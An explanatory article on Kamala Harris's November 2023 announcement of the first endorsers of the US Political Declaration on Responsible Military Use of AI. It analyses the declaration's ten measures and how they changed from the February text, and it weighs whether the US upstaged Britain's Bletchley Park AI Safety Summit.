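# Kamala Harris's November 2023 Announcement of Support for the US Declaration on Military AI

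## The US declaration on military AI before the London speech, February to October 2023

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, announced at the US embassy in London that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The announcement was a short passage in a longer speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Britain had opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the same day, which raises the questions of what the military announcement amounted to and whether the United States upstaged its host.

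The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy ("the Political Declaration") in February 2023 as a set of good practices for armed forces. A state that endorses it declares political support but takes on no new legal duty, so "endorse" is more accurate than "sign", the word many press reports used.

### Autonomous weapons, military AI and the law of war

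An autonomous weapon system, roughly as the Pentagon defines it, is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Weapons close to this have existed for years. As Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* (2023) explains, the US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems have automatic modes in which the computer identifies an incoming threat, picks the target and fires. A slightly wider definition would include old-fashioned landmines, which explode without any human decision. China has proposed a much narrower one, which would cover only indiscriminate lethal systems that no human oversees or can switch off. Diplomats have argued over the definition for so long partly because it would determine which weapons a ban covers.

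The Political Declaration's term "military AI capabilities" covers far more than weapons. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) insist that the term is not a euphemism for weapons, which they list alongside payroll, recruitment, promotions, the sorting of intelligence and software that helps commanders make decisions. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. Some of these uses are routine, but others can lead to deaths. If an algorithm mistakes a hospital for a military base and an officer trusts it, people may die even though a human fired the weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the case.

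International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties may fight. It requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, to call off attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. These duties apply to every weapon, but in 2023 there was disagreement over whether they were enough for military AI.

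### A treaty or voluntary rules

Human Rights Watch (2023) counted more than 70 countries that considered a new treaty on autonomous weapons necessary and urgent. It and its allies wanted the treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", ban autonomous weapons that target people, and set binding rules for other autonomous weapons. On 23 and 24 February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument.

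States had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2016. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision. The group produced eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019 and little since. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account in the *American Journal of International Law*, a clear majority of states favoured a binding instrument, yet the group could not agree even on what "lethal autonomous weapons systems" means. In May 2023 it considered several proposals, including draft articles from the United States and six other countries, but adopted none of them and settled for four sets of non-binding conclusions.

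Treaty supporters had begun to look for ways to avoid the need for consensus. In *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, Klare (2023) pointed to the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough. Others considered a separate conference of willing states, the route that produced the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

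The State Department (2023) gave Washington's fullest case against a treaty in a written statement to Breaking Defense in March. The department argued that it was "not the right time" because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, so a negotiation would probably fail. It thought states should first spell out what existing law requires of these weapons. The United States and five allies had made a proposal along those lines in 2022, and the department suggested that treaty supporters could back it as an intermediate step. The department also said that the military use of AI is a broader matter than AI in weapons, and that the Geneva group deals only with weapons.

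The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. States in Geneva did disagree, but the United States was one of those whose opposition prevented consensus, so it was citing a deadlock it had helped create. The point about scope is sound, but it is a reason to have broad rules alongside a weapons treaty, and hardly a reason to refuse the treaty.

Voluntary rules have a weakness of their own. Michael Klare, who also advises the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, said in the group's press release, *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity". A treaty would at least make violations unlawful, but it is less clear whether it would prevent them. A ban binds only the states that join it,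 and Breaking Defense asked whether Russia or China would abide by one, however many neutral countries signed.

### The Pentagon policies behind the text

Very little in the Political Declaration was new to the US military. In February 2020 the Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, had spent 15 months developing. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They require staff to remain answerable for the AI they use, the department to take steps against unintended bias, and the people who work with a system to understand it and be able to audit how engineers built it. Each system should also have a well-defined use and be tested for that use throughout its life, and its operators should be able to switch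 it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover both combat and non-combat uses.

The Department of Defense has had a separate policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Political Declaration. Its central rule requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from three before it is fielded. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

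The Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, despite a common belief that the directive requires one. Human Rights Watch criticized several aspects of the policy. Officials may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, and when campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The revision also removed several uses of the word "control", a term US diplomats had repeatedly opposed in multilateral talks.

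Much of the dispute is about that edit. A weapon could fail a test of "meaningful human control", but "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open what is appropriate and who decides, which in practice leaves the decision to the Pentagon.

The Political Declaration closely follows these policies, in places word for word. Under the 2020 principle "governable", the Pentagon undertook to keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The February declaration uses the same words, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Its call for senior officials to oversee the most consequential systems follows the directive. Even its most striking addition, a clause on human control over nuclear weapons, repeated a pledge that the United States, Britain and France had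 made in 2022. The State Department did not hide this overlap, and contrasted the published American policies with the "opaque" ones of Russia and China. But the declaration added almost nothing to what the United States had already promised, so the real test was whether other governments would make the same promises.

### The launch at The Hague

Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control and international security, launched the Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the end of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands organised the summit with South Korea. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended. The organisers had not invited Russia.

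The declaration contained twelve practices, including legal reviews, rigorous testing, safeguards against unintended behaviour and steps to reduce bias. Jenkins said that it could be "a focal point for international cooperation", according to the Associated Press' *U.S. launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (2023), and Reuters (2023) quoted her inviting all states to join. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* recounts that Jenkins presented it as a US document on which Washington would keep seeking comments from other states.

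At the summit's closing event, the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, presented a joint "call to action" that governments had agreed to. This text, which is easily confused with the US declaration, asked for continued international dialogue, affirmed that humans remain responsible for decisions made with AI, and invited states to write national strategies. Neither document mentioned the other. Just Security observed that the call to action was vaguer than the American text and committed its supporters to less.

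Fifty-seven governments, including China, backed the call to action. On the day, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, claimed more than 60, and the Associated Press reported 60. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not back the call. Supporting the call did not mean endorsing the Political Declaration, so the Hague figure does not measure early support for the American text.

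### Praise and criticism

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the American approach. Kahn told Breaking Defense that debate about bans focuses on autonomous weapons that "aren't being developed yet", while voluntary measures deal with "a lot of applications that are happening today", and that there was "a real need for building blocks". The point about current applications is strong, as the hospital example shows. But the claim that autonomous weapons weren't yet being developed was overstated even in early 2023. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had just told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were a "logical and inevitable next step" and that Ukraine was doing plenty of research towards them, although nobody had yet confirmed a case of a robot killing in combat entirely on its own.

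Campaigners for a treaty were scathing about the Political Declaration. Ousman Noor, government relations manager at Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, wrote on Twitter that it was "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Noor also called it an attempt to "radically undermine" the global effort towards a treaty. The coalition's statement, *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), called it a "significant step backwards" from the United States' own position. In the 2022 proposal with its five allies, the United States had accepted that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, but the declaration did neither.

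This is not quite accurate as a description of US policy. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that the new text complemented the 2022 proposal and did not replace it, and American diplomats confirmed this by May, when they put draft articles on prohibited weapons before the Geneva group. Noor's charge of sabotage is harder to settle. The United States had opposed a treaty long before February 2023 and could have kept opposing one without a declaration. But a government that has endorsed voluntary practices can point to them when campaigners ask why it will not negotiate binding ones, and that would suit the US government whether or not anyone there planned it.

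### Eight months without a named endorser

All of this assumed that other governments would endorse the declaration. In April the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still called the text a "unilateral statement". Its *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) warned that the declaration could "easily die on the vine" without significant American effort. In August a US diplomat told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, that the declaration would be a starting point for dialogue "among endorsing states".

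The February text describes throughout what "the endorsing States" believe and will do, as if they already existed. This wording has misled people. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the State Department had unveiled the declaration together with "other endorsing nation states". But *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, published in the *American Journal of International Law* on 30 October 2023, more than eight months after the launch, recorded that "no endorsing states have been announced".

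Harris spoke two days later. *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), which the White House released that day, listed the first countries to be publicly named as supporters, though some governments may well have told Washington of their support privately before then. Calling the listed countries "new signatories" is wrong because they had endorsed the declaration, not signed it, and no country besides the United States had done so before them.

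## What Harris announced on 1 November 2023 and what the declaration says

### The speech and the first list of countries

Harris spoke mostly about civilian AI. The military passage in the transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is two short paragraphs totalling fewer than 80 words. Harris said the United States had introduced principles for military AI earlier that year, announced that 30 countries had joined the American commitment, and called on others to join. The other US announcements that day included an AI Safety Institute, draft rules for the federal government's use of AI, more than $200 million from ten foundations, a hackathon on blocking scam calls that use AI-generated voices, and plans for international work on labelling AI-generated content.

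Sources give three different totals for the countries that had endorsed the declaration. Harris said 30. The White House fact sheet listed 31 by name, not counting the United States. Steene and Jenks, who both advise the US military, wrote on 13 November that Harris had announced 32, which matches the list plus the United States. The list is the best evidence, so the right figure for 1 November is 31 countries besides the US. Harris may have used a count from before the last government confirmed, but this is a guess. *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023), a press article that the Center for a New American Security reposted, counts the United States as one of 31 signatories, although the White House list does not include it.

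Of the 31 first endorsers, 24 were European. The others were Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Morocco, Liberia and Malawi. Twenty-one belonged to NATO, which had adopted its own principles for military AI in 2021. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes NATO's principles as substantially similar to the Pentagon's, so most of them were promising little beyond what they had already accepted as allies.

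China, Russia, India, Israel and Ukraine had not endorsed the declaration, nor had any country in Latin America, where governments had called for a binding treaty in February. Of the three countries usually seen as leaders in autonomous weapons, only the United States had endorsed it. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023) suggested that Israel and Ukraine did not endorse it because they were using AI in their wars. This is plausible, but the article quotes neither government.

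Some friendly governments were also missing from the list, including South Korea and Poland, which had co-sponsored the American draft articles in Geneva in May, and the Netherlands, which had hosted the summit where the US launched the declaration. South Korea and the Netherlands joined within weeks, according to a U.S. State Department statement from later in November, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).

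### The ten measures

Harris did not mention that the text had changed since February. The revised version is usually dated 9 November. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, uses that date, and DailyAI reported that the State Department posted the announcement on 1 November and the details on 9 November. The new text was public by 10 November, when DailyAI summarized its ten measures. So for about a week after the speech, anyone who looked up the declaration probably found the old version, which included a clause on nuclear weapons that the revision had dropped.

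The revised text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, fits on two pages. It has an introductory paragraph, ten measures lettered A to J that states "should" implement, and six things that endorsing states "will" do.

Under Measure A, states should make sure that their military organizations adopt and implement the principles. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, pointed out that this leaves out intelligence agencies outside the military, such as the CIA, even if they use AI to identify targets. Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" so that they use military AI in line with international law. Steene and Jenks explain that a legal review is only one example. Training in the law of war and a system for reporting violations would be others. States should also consider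 how AI could help them protect civilians, even beyond what the law requires.

Harris made this sound stricter in London when she said the principles included "a rigorous legal review process for AI decision-making", but neither version of the declaration contains such a process. A government can follow measure B without reviewing a particular system if it takes other steps it considers appropriate. The word "rigorous" appears only in measure I, where it applies to testing. Harris also described a commitment that AI systems always operate within international humanitarian law. That is closer to the text, whose introduction says any use of AI in armed conflict must accord with states' obligations under that law, but those obligations already applied to every state.

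Measures C, E and G are about people. Under C, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately" oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure or misuse would have serious consequences. The model is the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks note that C does not cover the use of a system, which they regard as a matter for other measures. Under E, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care". The measure says "relevant" because different people build, field and operate a system. "Appropriate" is much looser. Appropriate care must include obeying the law of war, but a Pentagon strategy that Steene and Jenks cite also describes care as reducing risks while letting development continue "at the pace the Department needs". Under G, people who use a system or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand what it can and cannot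 do. They should also learn to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking.

The remaining measures concern the systems themselves. Under D, states should take steps to "minimize unintended bias". Steene and Jenks defend both "minimize" and "unintended", because nobody can eliminate bias completely and militaries sometimes want it, for example when software that screens candidates for promotion favours people with language skills. This is reasonable for promotions, but the word "unintended" also means that D does not cover harmful bias that a government builds in on purpose, as in a surveillance tool designed to single out an ethnic group. Other rules might forbid such a tool.

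Under F, a military's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to understand and audit its data, methods and design documents. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that this gives no such right to anyone outside the defence establishment. Under H, each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", which makes it easier to know what to test. Under I, testing should cover safety, security and effectiveness for as long as the system exists. Under J, states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failure, such as being able to notice unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. For both testing and safeguards, Steene and Jenks interpret "appropriate" to mean that precautions should be stricter when the possible failures are worse.

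Some flexibility of this kind was unavoidable because the declaration covers everything from payroll software to missiles, and tests fit for a missile would be absurd for payroll. But the government that wants to field a system also decides how bad its failure would be and what precautions are appropriate. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, though the text sets no deadline or format for this and creates no inspections. Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance in any case. Rosen notes that AI often leaves no physical trace on a weapon, and that the same system may switch between modes with and without AI.

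The six commitments otherwise mostly aim to spread the declaration. Endorsing states will implement the measures, make their support public, back other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to the rest of the world.

According to the United States, none of this is legally binding. In the Lieber Institute's *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, suggested that measure J might be an exception. Existing law implies that a weapon should stop if it can no longer tell soldiers from civilians. But measure J covers any "unintended behavior", including failures that would break no law, so governments that endorse it are promising more than the law demands. The International Court of Justice has held states to public promises before, when it found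 that French officials' statements had bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

This is a stretch, because the court looked for a clear intention to be bound, and the United States has consistently denied having one. Nasu concedes that the word "should" also suggests no such intention. He also suggests a slower but more convincing route. If many militaries build similar safeguards and come to see them as legally required, the practice could become customary law, which would bind China and Russia too unless they objected.

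### How the measures would apply to a targeting aid

Suppose an army uses software that scans drone footage and marks buildings that look like enemy command posts. An officer then decides whether to attack, so the software is not an autonomous weapon. It keeps learning after deployment because each week it retrains on corrections from the army's analysts.

Under measure B, the army should take appropriate steps to make sure it uses the software lawfully. Lawyers might review it, but they might not have to. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges many states to review new weapons, covers "weapons, means or methods of warfare", and Rosen notes that software which only supports decisions may fall outside it. The declaration does cover such software, which is an advantage over weapons law, but a course on the law of war could count as the appropriate step.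 Even if lawyers review the software, they review the current version, and three months later the army is using a different one. The introduction to the declaration refers to "relevant stages throughout the life cycle", which suggests a further review but leaves the army to decide when.

Measure G covers the officer's training. The training might teach that the software is reliable in open country but often wrong in towns, where a hospital with radio masts can look like a headquarters. Knowing this should help the officer question the software's suggestions. But the software's weak points can change as it retrains, and the officer may then be watching for the wrong errors. A careful army would repeat the training after significant updates. The measure does not explicitly call for this, although an officer with outdated training would hardly "sufficiently understand" the system.

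Only Measure I deals directly with systems that keep learning. The army should make sure, for instance by monitoring, that updates have not degraded "critical safety features". A filter that stops the software from marking hospitals and schools would presumably be such a feature, so the army should check that it still works after each update. A general loss of accuracy might not count as a failed safety feature, but the army should be testing effectiveness throughout the software's life anyway. Because a failure could mean bombing a hospital, the software would fall near the strict end of Steene and Jenks's sliding scale.

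Under measure J, the army should be able to notice when something goes wrong and respond. Noticing is harder than responding, since the army can switch the software off and have its analysts study the footage themselves. If each update makes the software slightly quicker to mark a building as military, no single week looks alarming. Nasu writes that "unintended behavior" is difficult to calibrate as a trigger, and that engineers will eventually need measurable thresholds. He thinks states could plausibly argue that a safeguard should be triggered if a system designed to cause death or destruction becomes even slightly worse at telling targets from civilians, while a small drone that becomes worse at avoiding obstacles can often carry on. The declaration contains no thresholds, so the army would have to set its own.

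The four measures would be a useful checklist for an army that wanted to use this software responsibly. But an army with no such intention could comply on paper with a short course and some light monitoring, and the declaration gives no one else a way to object.

### What changed after February

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced the twelve practices of the February version, so the versions can be compared. These are the main differences.

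| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | "effective steps" | "appropriate steps" |
| Protecting civilians | no separate provision | states should consider how AI could help |
| Senior oversight | covers "all" high-consequence systems | "effectively and appropriately"; no "all" |
| Care by personnel | includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | no mention of levels of human judgment |
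| Principles | states "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | militaries "adopt and implement these principles" |
| Auditing | "auditable" methods, data and documents | "transparent to and auditable by" defence personnel |
| Training | capabilities and limitations | adds automation bias |
| Switching off | an ability that states should build in | an example of a safeguard |
| Exports | a subject for further talks | no mention |
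| Nuclear weapons | human control | no mention |

Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, wrote that the revision consolidated twelve principles into ten and added material on automation bias and the protection of civilians. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Michael Depp (2024), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, attributed most of the changes to haggling over individual words. Apart from the nuclear clause, he considered them all either improvements or "exceedingly minor".

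Under the February version of the declaration, states were supposed to design military AI so that they could switch it off. In the November version, this became one example of an appropriate safeguard. There may be a good reason for the change, because switching some systems off mid-task could be more dangerous than leaving them on, but it is still a weaker promise. The loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment" also matters. The Pentagon had preferred that phrase to "meaningful human control", which campaigners wanted, and the November text contains neither. It still refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control", and under its training measure, people should be able to make informed judgments about using a system.

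Depp was also wrong to write that the new version "completely abandoned" the commitment to keep discussing the practices and to promote them to other states. The drafters moved it from the last of the twelve practices in February to the things that endorsing states "will" do in November, which is if anything firmer than "should". They dropped only the part about exports.

Depp also saw a stronger commitment in the new wording on audits, because methods and data must now be transparent as well as auditable. He is right about transparency, but the November text limits the auditors to a state's own defence staff, while the February text did not specify who they would be. He read the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps against bias as a sign that states should fix bias before it appears. A simpler explanation is that "proactive steps" comes from NATO's principle on bias, which Steene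 and Jenks quote, since most of the countries on the first list were NATO members.

### The nuclear clause

The February text included a clause that states should keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version omits it because, according to Depp, many signatories did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. He names no governments, but the explanation is plausible. Ireland and Malawi, both on the first list, belong to the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons, so it would be awkward for them to make a promise about how to manage decisions to use such weapons.

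Dropping the clause made little practical difference. The only nuclear powers among the first endorsers were the United States, Britain and France, which had already made the same pledge in identical words in their *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A promise from China or Russia would have mattered much more, but neither had endorsed the declaration. Kahn suggested that the nuclear powers should make a separate commitment, which "could be an easy win".

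China did agree to something similar a year later. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This is narrower than the clause in the February declaration, which covers "informing" a decision. Informing would include the sensors and analysis that warn a president of incoming missiles, which the Lima wording does not clearly cover.

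According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, by July 2026 India, Pakistan and all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made some statement in favour of human control. The United States had repeated its pledge that May. But the nuclear powers had not agreed on what limits the principle of human control places on AI, and the major ones were holding no talks on how to put it into practice.

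## Whether the United States upstaged the British summit

### What Sunak wanted, and what happened that week

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023, after seeking President Biden's backing for it on a visit to Washington. In a speech on 26 October, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said he hoped the summit would lead to the first international statement on the risks of AI, an expert panel to report on the science, and closer work with AI companies so that governments could help check models before release. He also announced "the world's first AI Safety Institute", a government body that would test new models, and said Britain would not rush to regulate. Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports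 the view that Sunak also wanted to show that Britain was an important player in AI.

On Monday 30 October, Biden signed an executive order, a directive to the federal government that does not need a vote in Congress. It required companies whose AI systems could threaten national security, the economy or public health to share their safety test results with the government. The same day, the G7 group of rich democracies published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

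The summit opened on Wednesday 1 November at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles from London. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the summit that the United States would set up its own AI safety institute. Harris also announced the institute in her speech at the US embassy. The speech began at 1:44 pm and lasted 15 minutes, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). Harris met Sunak at Downing Street that evening and went to Bletchley the next day, when Sunak closed the summit and formally launched the British institute.

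### Timing and intent

A Reuters report in the Gulf Times said that "some suggested Harris had upstaged Sunak", without naming them. Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) named a critic, Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe and had no obvious stake in the dispute. Menon said the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive", because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead.

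A British official gave Bloomberg a different account, saying that the United States had told London about its institute months earlier and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. The official was probably telling the truth, despite having a motive to deny that an ally had outmanoeuvred Britain. Raimondo announced the institute on stage at the summit and promised a formal partnership with its British counterpart, which would have been strange if the hosts had known nothing about it.

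If the official was right, Stickings (2023), a reporter for The National, was wrong to describe the American institute as an imitation of Sunak's. Nigel Toon, the head of the British AI company Graphcore, found it "fascinating" that the Americans announced an institute just as Britain did, but advance planning would also explain the timing. It would also mean that Sunak's government already knew a second institute was coming when he claimed the world's first on 26 October.

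The official's assurance covered the institute but not the speech. DW's *AI summit in UK seeks global consensus on mitigating risk* (2023) reported that Harris caused "some surprise among UK officials" by speaking at the embassy on the summit's first day. Bloomberg said the White House chose a separate venue to get more press attention and that Harris's team was pleased with the attention it got.

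Politico reported on the motives in a 1 November story that began "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss". The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, later reprinted the story in full as *FLASHBACK* (2024). Harris's aides told Politico that one aim was to tell the world the American approach should be the blueprint for every country, including Britain. Several officials also said Harris had pushed the administration to have a finished executive order ready to promote.

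These aides were anonymous and had good reason to make Harris look powerful. The group that reprinted the story did so in July 2024 to praise Harris, who was by then running for president. But the White House had said much the same thing openly. About half an hour before the speech, Harris's office sent reporters a background note, which Bilbassy-Charters reproduced. According to the note, Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present American domestic policy as a model for the world. In the speech, Harris said the administration intended its policies to "serve as a model for global policy".

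So the White House plainly meant to claim leadership, and it used the week of the summit to do it. That does not show that it wanted to embarrass Sunak, since it could compete with Britain for attention and still want the summit to go well. The note contains no criticism of the British government or its summit, and an American official told Bloomberg that the two governments had worked closely on both the summit and the American announcements.

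The United States was also not the only one competing. Attendees told Reuters that the United States, the European Union and China had all tried to assert their dominance. Vera Jourova, a vice-president of the European Commission, said "I came here to sell our AI Act", referring to the EU's forthcoming law. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* accused the United States of using the event to "flog its own domestic AI agenda", but noted that Britain had used it to promote its new supercomputers.

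### The "full spectrum" of risks

Harris argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She acknowledged that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action, then turned to harms that were already happening. She gave three examples: an older man losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, an abusive partner threatening a woman with explicit deepfakes, and an innocent father going to prison because of biased facial recognition. After each example, she asked whether this was not "existential" for those affected.

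The summit had a narrower scope. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, it would focus on two dangers of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. People might misuse these models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, or humans might lose control of them. The government thought existing international forums and national policies were the best way to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, likewise said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak did not want to duplicate the work of bodies such as the G7.

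Politico called the speech "a gentle rebuke" to the summit, which is a fair reading. The White House note said that many people in the debate wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, a description that clearly fit the British agenda for the summit. It said Harris was using her visit to Britain to argue for tackling other harms as well.

The two governments' positions were closer than the coverage implied. Britain released *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the opening of the summit, probably before Harris spoke. The declaration lists fairness, privacy and reducing bias among the issues that need attention and calls all of them "critically important". Sunak had also said on 26 October that the British institute would examine social harms such as bias and misinformation. Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the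 summit, told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown".

Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said that early signs had pointed to a summit almost entirely about distant dangers, but that its scope appeared to have shifted late in the process (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, TIME). American pressure may have contributed to the shift. An anonymous source in ITPro Today's article said that Harris's office helped to get civil society leaders invited. If so, the Americans influenced the summit more by helping to decide who attended than by giving a speech 50 miles away. Harris repeated the full-spectrum message at Bletchley on 2 November and believed it had been well received, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*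 (Green, 2023).

### Guests who left early

Harris's absence on the first day was at most a minor snub. The organisers had set that day aside for discussions among experts, companies and campaigners, and senior politicians and executives were to meet on the second. Sunak's science secretary, Michelle Donelan, opened the event, and Raimondo represented the United States.

The early departures are better grounds for complaint. DW reported that some of the summit's attendees left Bletchley early because Harris held meetings with them. A source in Britain's technology department told Reuters that the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, but added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." The remark is anonymous, but it deserves some weight because British officials otherwise spent the week saying they were delighted.

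It is hard to tell how much the departures hurt the summit. DW did not say how many guests left, and its article got at least one figure wrong, reporting that more than 50 nations signed the Bletchley Declaration. The British government had limited the summit to around 100 participants, while about 250 people came to the embassy, so most of Harris's audience cannot have come from Bletchley. Still, even a few absences are noticeable in a small meeting, and anyone who travelled to London for the 1:44 pm speech missed a good part of the day.

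### The British replies and the results

Sunak rejected the idea that Washington had upstaged the summit. "I think actually the opposite," he told Politico's podcast, and said he was really pleased that the Americans had chosen that moment for the speech and the executive order. At Downing Street he told Harris that the speech had been "incredibly significant". A Downing Street source told The Independent (*Vice president Harris sets out measures*), "It's all part of it," and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told TIME, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing."

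This is all weak evidence, because Sunak could hardly have complained in public about his most important guest, especially during the summit. The summit's results are a better test. Sunak (2023) listed four in his closing statement, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. All the countries present had signed a statement on the risks, and they had agreed to nominate experts for a scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Companies and like-minded governments would work together on testing new models before release. South Korea and France would host further summits.

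These were almost what Sunak had asked for a week earlier, and the United States had supported them. The agreement on testing was the least substantial. Perrigo noted that three leading companies had already promised Britain early or priority access to their models in June, and that Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed.

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged the summit a success in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, but he had reservations. He wrote that the "assertive positioning" of the United States beforehand could have made Britain look lightweight, and that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership. He also thought British influence over AI might already have peaked.

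Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, objected to the word "upstaged". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he suggested that a more optimistic country would have seen a smaller power's initiative "acting as a forcing function" on a superpower, meaning that the summit gave Washington a deadline. As a former senior official, Martin might be expected to defend a British initiative, but Politico's reporting offers him some support. A White House official recalled that in June, the month Sunak announced the summit, Harris demanded a timetable for the executive order. The official did not say that the summit was the reason, and the administration had already decided to issue an order, so the summit affected its timing at most.

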